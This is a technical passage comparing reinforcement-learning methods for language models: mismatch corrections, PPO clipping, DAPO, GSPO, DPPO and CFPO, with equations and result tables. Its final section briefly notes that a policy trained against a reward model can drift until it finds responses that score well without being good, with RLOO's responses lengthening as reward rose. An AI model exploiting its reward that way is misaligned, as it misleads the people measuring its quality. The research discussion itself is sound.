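The standard correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's loss by π_old/q_old, up to a cap. Some methods also discard whole responses whose total mismatch is too large. In the VeXact study, a run that combined the two came close to the run without mismatch.

Qi and colleagues found the opposite for truncation, which made their runs collapse sooner, both with and without clipping. Both groups trained on maths problems that the starting model could already solve some of the time, but they used different models, and only the VeXact study's best version also discarded whole responses. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mostly affects rare tokens and so biases the update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support for this. Its method, which uses a looser cap for tokens the model is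 less confident about, had the best average over five benchmarks on three mixture-of-experts models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that such corrections sometimes only postpone the collapse.

Marek and Ryabinin trace the instability to a term they call drift. A token's score is the gradient of its log-probability. At any point in a response, the average update is

(average advantage) × (average score) + covariance of advantage and score

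with averages over the sampler's choices. The covariance carries the useful information about which tokens did better. The average score is zero if the sampler and trainer agree. If they disagree, the first term pulls the trainer towards the sampler wherever the response is going well and pushes it away wherever the response is going badly, whichever token is better. The sampler then copies the trainer's new weights, so the error compounds.

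Score centering subtracts the average score from each token's score. On models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat importance sampling when the sampler was quantized (stored its numbers with fewer bits).

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared these corrections with PPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps, three times per setting. One sampler was quantized, and another was stale, keeping the initial weights throughout. Deviation in the table is the KL divergence from a model trained without mismatch, divided by the KL divergence between two such models. Accuracy, in percent, started at 8.2 and reached 46.5 without mismatch.

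| Method | Quantized: deviation | Quantized: accuracy | Stale: deviation | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 |
| PPO without clipping | 336 | 0.0 | 534 | 0.0 |
| PPO | 14.3 | 26.2 | 699 | 0.0 |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Importance sampling and centering | 1.11 | 46.0 | 2.1 | 32.0 |

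PPO took four updates per batch, and the plain policy gradient took one. With the quantized sampler, clipping undid the damage from the extra updates, but PPO still did no better than the plain policy gradient. With the stale sampler, clipping didn't help.

The second failure occurred because Li and colleagues measured PPO's ratios from the trainer's weights just before each batch, so the ratios left out all the change since the sampler's last refresh. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, PPO measured change from the sampler and still worked when the data was stale. The decoupled objective of Hilton and colleagues avoids this failure by including an extra factor that corrects for the behaviour policy, a factor PPO lacked in Li and colleagues' experiments.

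Score centering copes with quantization but not with staleness. *Sampler Replay* (2026) tested it with a sampler that refreshed its weights every 64 steps, and score centering failed on its own. Adding importance weights made it work on Countdown but not on a set of school maths problems. The importance weights also shrink the gradients, so part of their benefit may come from a lower effective learning rate.

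### A rare token and a common one

A fixed range for the ratio lets the probability of a rare action change much less than that of a common one, and a large vocabulary has many rare tokens. Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two changes in a token's probability. The table adds the total variation distance for each, assuming that every other token's probability moves in the opposite direction.

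| | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Total variation distance | Within 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | no |
| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | yes |

The second change shifts about 19 times as much probability as the first, yet PPO clips only the first. PPO uses only the sampled token's ratio, which is a noisy estimate of the change in the whole distribution. Software mismatch adds to the noise. Qi and colleagues found that even with identical weights, ratios fluctuated wildly for rare tokens, while the differences in probability stayed small.

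### DAPO's asymmetric range

DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and raises the upper one to 1.28:

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − 0.2, 1 + 0.28) · A )

The higher clipping limit is meant to keep the model from becoming too certain too early. In the first runs with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became almost identical. Raising the limit made the responses more varied.

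The change is modest for any one token. A token with a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. If it rose by the maximum in every batch, it would pass 0.50 after 16 batches instead of 22.

The new clip range had a modest effect on accuracy too. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students, averaging the score over 32 attempts. They added their techniques one at a time, and the new clip range raised the score from 36 to 38. All the techniques together raised it from 30 to 50. The largest single gain, 8 points, came from discarding prompts that the model always or never solved. A two-point gain on one small test is weak evidence that the new clip range improves accuracy, though the rise in entropy supports the explanation.

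DAPO did not loosen the lower limit because doing so might push some tokens' probabilities to zero. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed and the reward dropped. Removing both worked best. These results agree with DAPO that loosening only the lower limit is dangerous, but suggest that the upper limit isn't the main thing slowing learning.

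### Whole-sequence ratios

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that since the reward belongs to the whole response, the ratio should too. Their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over a response y of |y| tokens:

s = ( π_new(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/|y|)

GSPO then clips s, so the whole response either contributes to the update or drops out. The Qwen team at Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

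Averaging keeps s very close to 1, so the limits have to be only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the GRPO baseline. The upper limit allows a 1,000-token response to become about 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely. Changes within a response can also cancel. For example, doubling one token's probability and halving another's leaves s unchanged.

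In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with four updates per batch. GSPO learned faster than GRPO with the same compute, although the share of tokens it clipped was about a hundred times larger. It was also stable without Routing Replay, which GRPO needed to converge. About 10 percent of the experts the model used for a given response changed after each update. These changes make individual token ratios jump but affect their average less.

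According to the GSPO paper, GRPO's token weights add noise, while a ratio for the whole sequence uses importance sampling correctly. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the sequence weights and keeping the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so the results seem to come from the clipping. This is expected with limits as tight as GSPO's, because a weight within 0.04 percent of 1 barely changes the gradient.

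### Limiting the change in probability

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), from Qi and colleagues, keeps the one-sided logic of clipping but replaces the test on the ratio. For each token, the objective is M · r · A, where

M = 0 if (r − 1) · A > 0 and D > δ, and M = 1 otherwise

In the simplest version, D is |π_new − q_old|, the absolute change in the sampled token's probability since the sampler produced it. With δ at 0.1, for example, this would let the rare token in the table rise and stop the common one from falling further. The simple version misses changes among the tokens the model didn't sample. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens did about as well as the simple version.

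One stability test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so training with a sound method should bring its score close to 100 percent. Two methods with no limit on policy change collapsed, even at the very low learning rates typical of language model training. DPPO stayed stable and came close to 100 percent, but it also collapsed when it measured policy change from recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's.

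They then looked for the smallest safeguard that would work. Starting from an unstable method, they blocked only updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, even though at most 0.5 percent of updates were this extreme. A threshold of 0.8 was not enough. This is good evidence that, at least on this task, much of the damage comes from a few large drops in the probability of tokens to which the model had given a high probability.

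The DPPO and VeXact results conflict on whether using the sampler's probabilities is enough to keep training stable. GRPO with those probabilities lost more than half its reward in the VeXact study, while DPPO with them was stable. The type of limit may explain the difference, since noise on rare tokens triggers ratio clipping but large falls in the probability of common tokens don't. However, the studies also used different models. Comparing DPPO directly with VeXact would help settle the question.

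Two later papers criticize DPPO's test. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that DPPO uses the same threshold at every position in a response. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions whether the sampled token's ratio is a reliable sign that an update will increase the divergence. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which appeared before DPPO, proposes a stricter rule that drops the whole response if any token exceeds the limit. The paper argues that blocking one token's gradient does not reduce the divergence between the sampler and trainer.

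### Replacing clipping with a penalty

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, remove the flat part of the loss altogether. Their method, CFPO, takes the quadratic penalty from SPO, one of the methods that GTR was compared with on robots, and uses it for every token:

r · A − |A| · (r − 1)² / (2ε)

With an advantage of 1 and ε at 0.2, the slope of this objective is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. The slope therefore shrinks as the ratio rises towards the clipping limit of 1.2 and becomes negative beyond it, so updates then lower the ratio.

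The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 7,500 maths problems, and varied how many times each batch was reused. GRPO collapsed at 8 passes over each batch on the two smaller models and at 16 on the largest. CFPO was stable at 8 passes on all three models but broke down at 16 on the smallest and largest. Its penalty therefore let the two smaller models, but not the largest, tolerate more reuse. Where both methods were stable, they did about equally well on a test of competition maths, but CFPO did worse on school maths problems with two of the models.

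Neither splitting fresh data into up to eight minibatches nor making four passes over each batch caused GRPO training to collapse on its own, but combining them did.

CFPO still limits the ratio, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out for SPO, so it doesn't solve the problem with rare tokens. For the rare token in the table, with a ratio of 100, CFPO's slope would be −494. If software mismatch caused part of that ratio, the noise would produce a huge gradient under CFPO, whereas clipping would give a zero gradient.

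### Whether the reference model helps

GRPO's original objective includes a KL penalty to a reference model, while DAPO leaves it out. DAPO argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. DAPO's step-by-step results don't include a test of removing it.

Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with RLOO, a clipped method without a critic, on a different kind of task. They used each method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model of human preferences. General ability is the average over six benchmarks, instruction following is the score on IFEval, and preference is the score on Arena-Hard, where another model judges the responses.

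| | General ability | Instruction following | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.603 | 59.6 | 6.5 |
| RLOO with reference KL | 0.531 | 47.0 | 21.8 |
| RLOO without | 0.505 | 44.1 | 22.1 |
| CFPO with reference KL | 0.577 | 55.6 | 20.1 |
| CFPO without | 0.572 | 54.2 | 22.5 |

The reference penalty preserved slightly more of the original model's abilities and slightly lowered the preference scores, as expected from a limit on total drift. For RLOO, most of the difference in general ability came from one benchmark of school maths problems. Replacing clipping with the quadratic penalty preserved more of the original abilities than the reference penalty did. These differences are small, and the experiment used only one strength of the penalty, the software's default.

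Each position may be right for its own task. A reward model is only an approximation, so a policy that drifts far enough can find responses that score well without being good. RLOO's responses grew longer as its reward rose, especially with a weak reference penalty or none. A program that checks a final answer is harder to exploit this way. For reasoning, it is unclear whether a reference penalty would prevent collapse, because Çağatan and colleagues set it to zero in the runs where GRPO failed after 8 or 16 passes.
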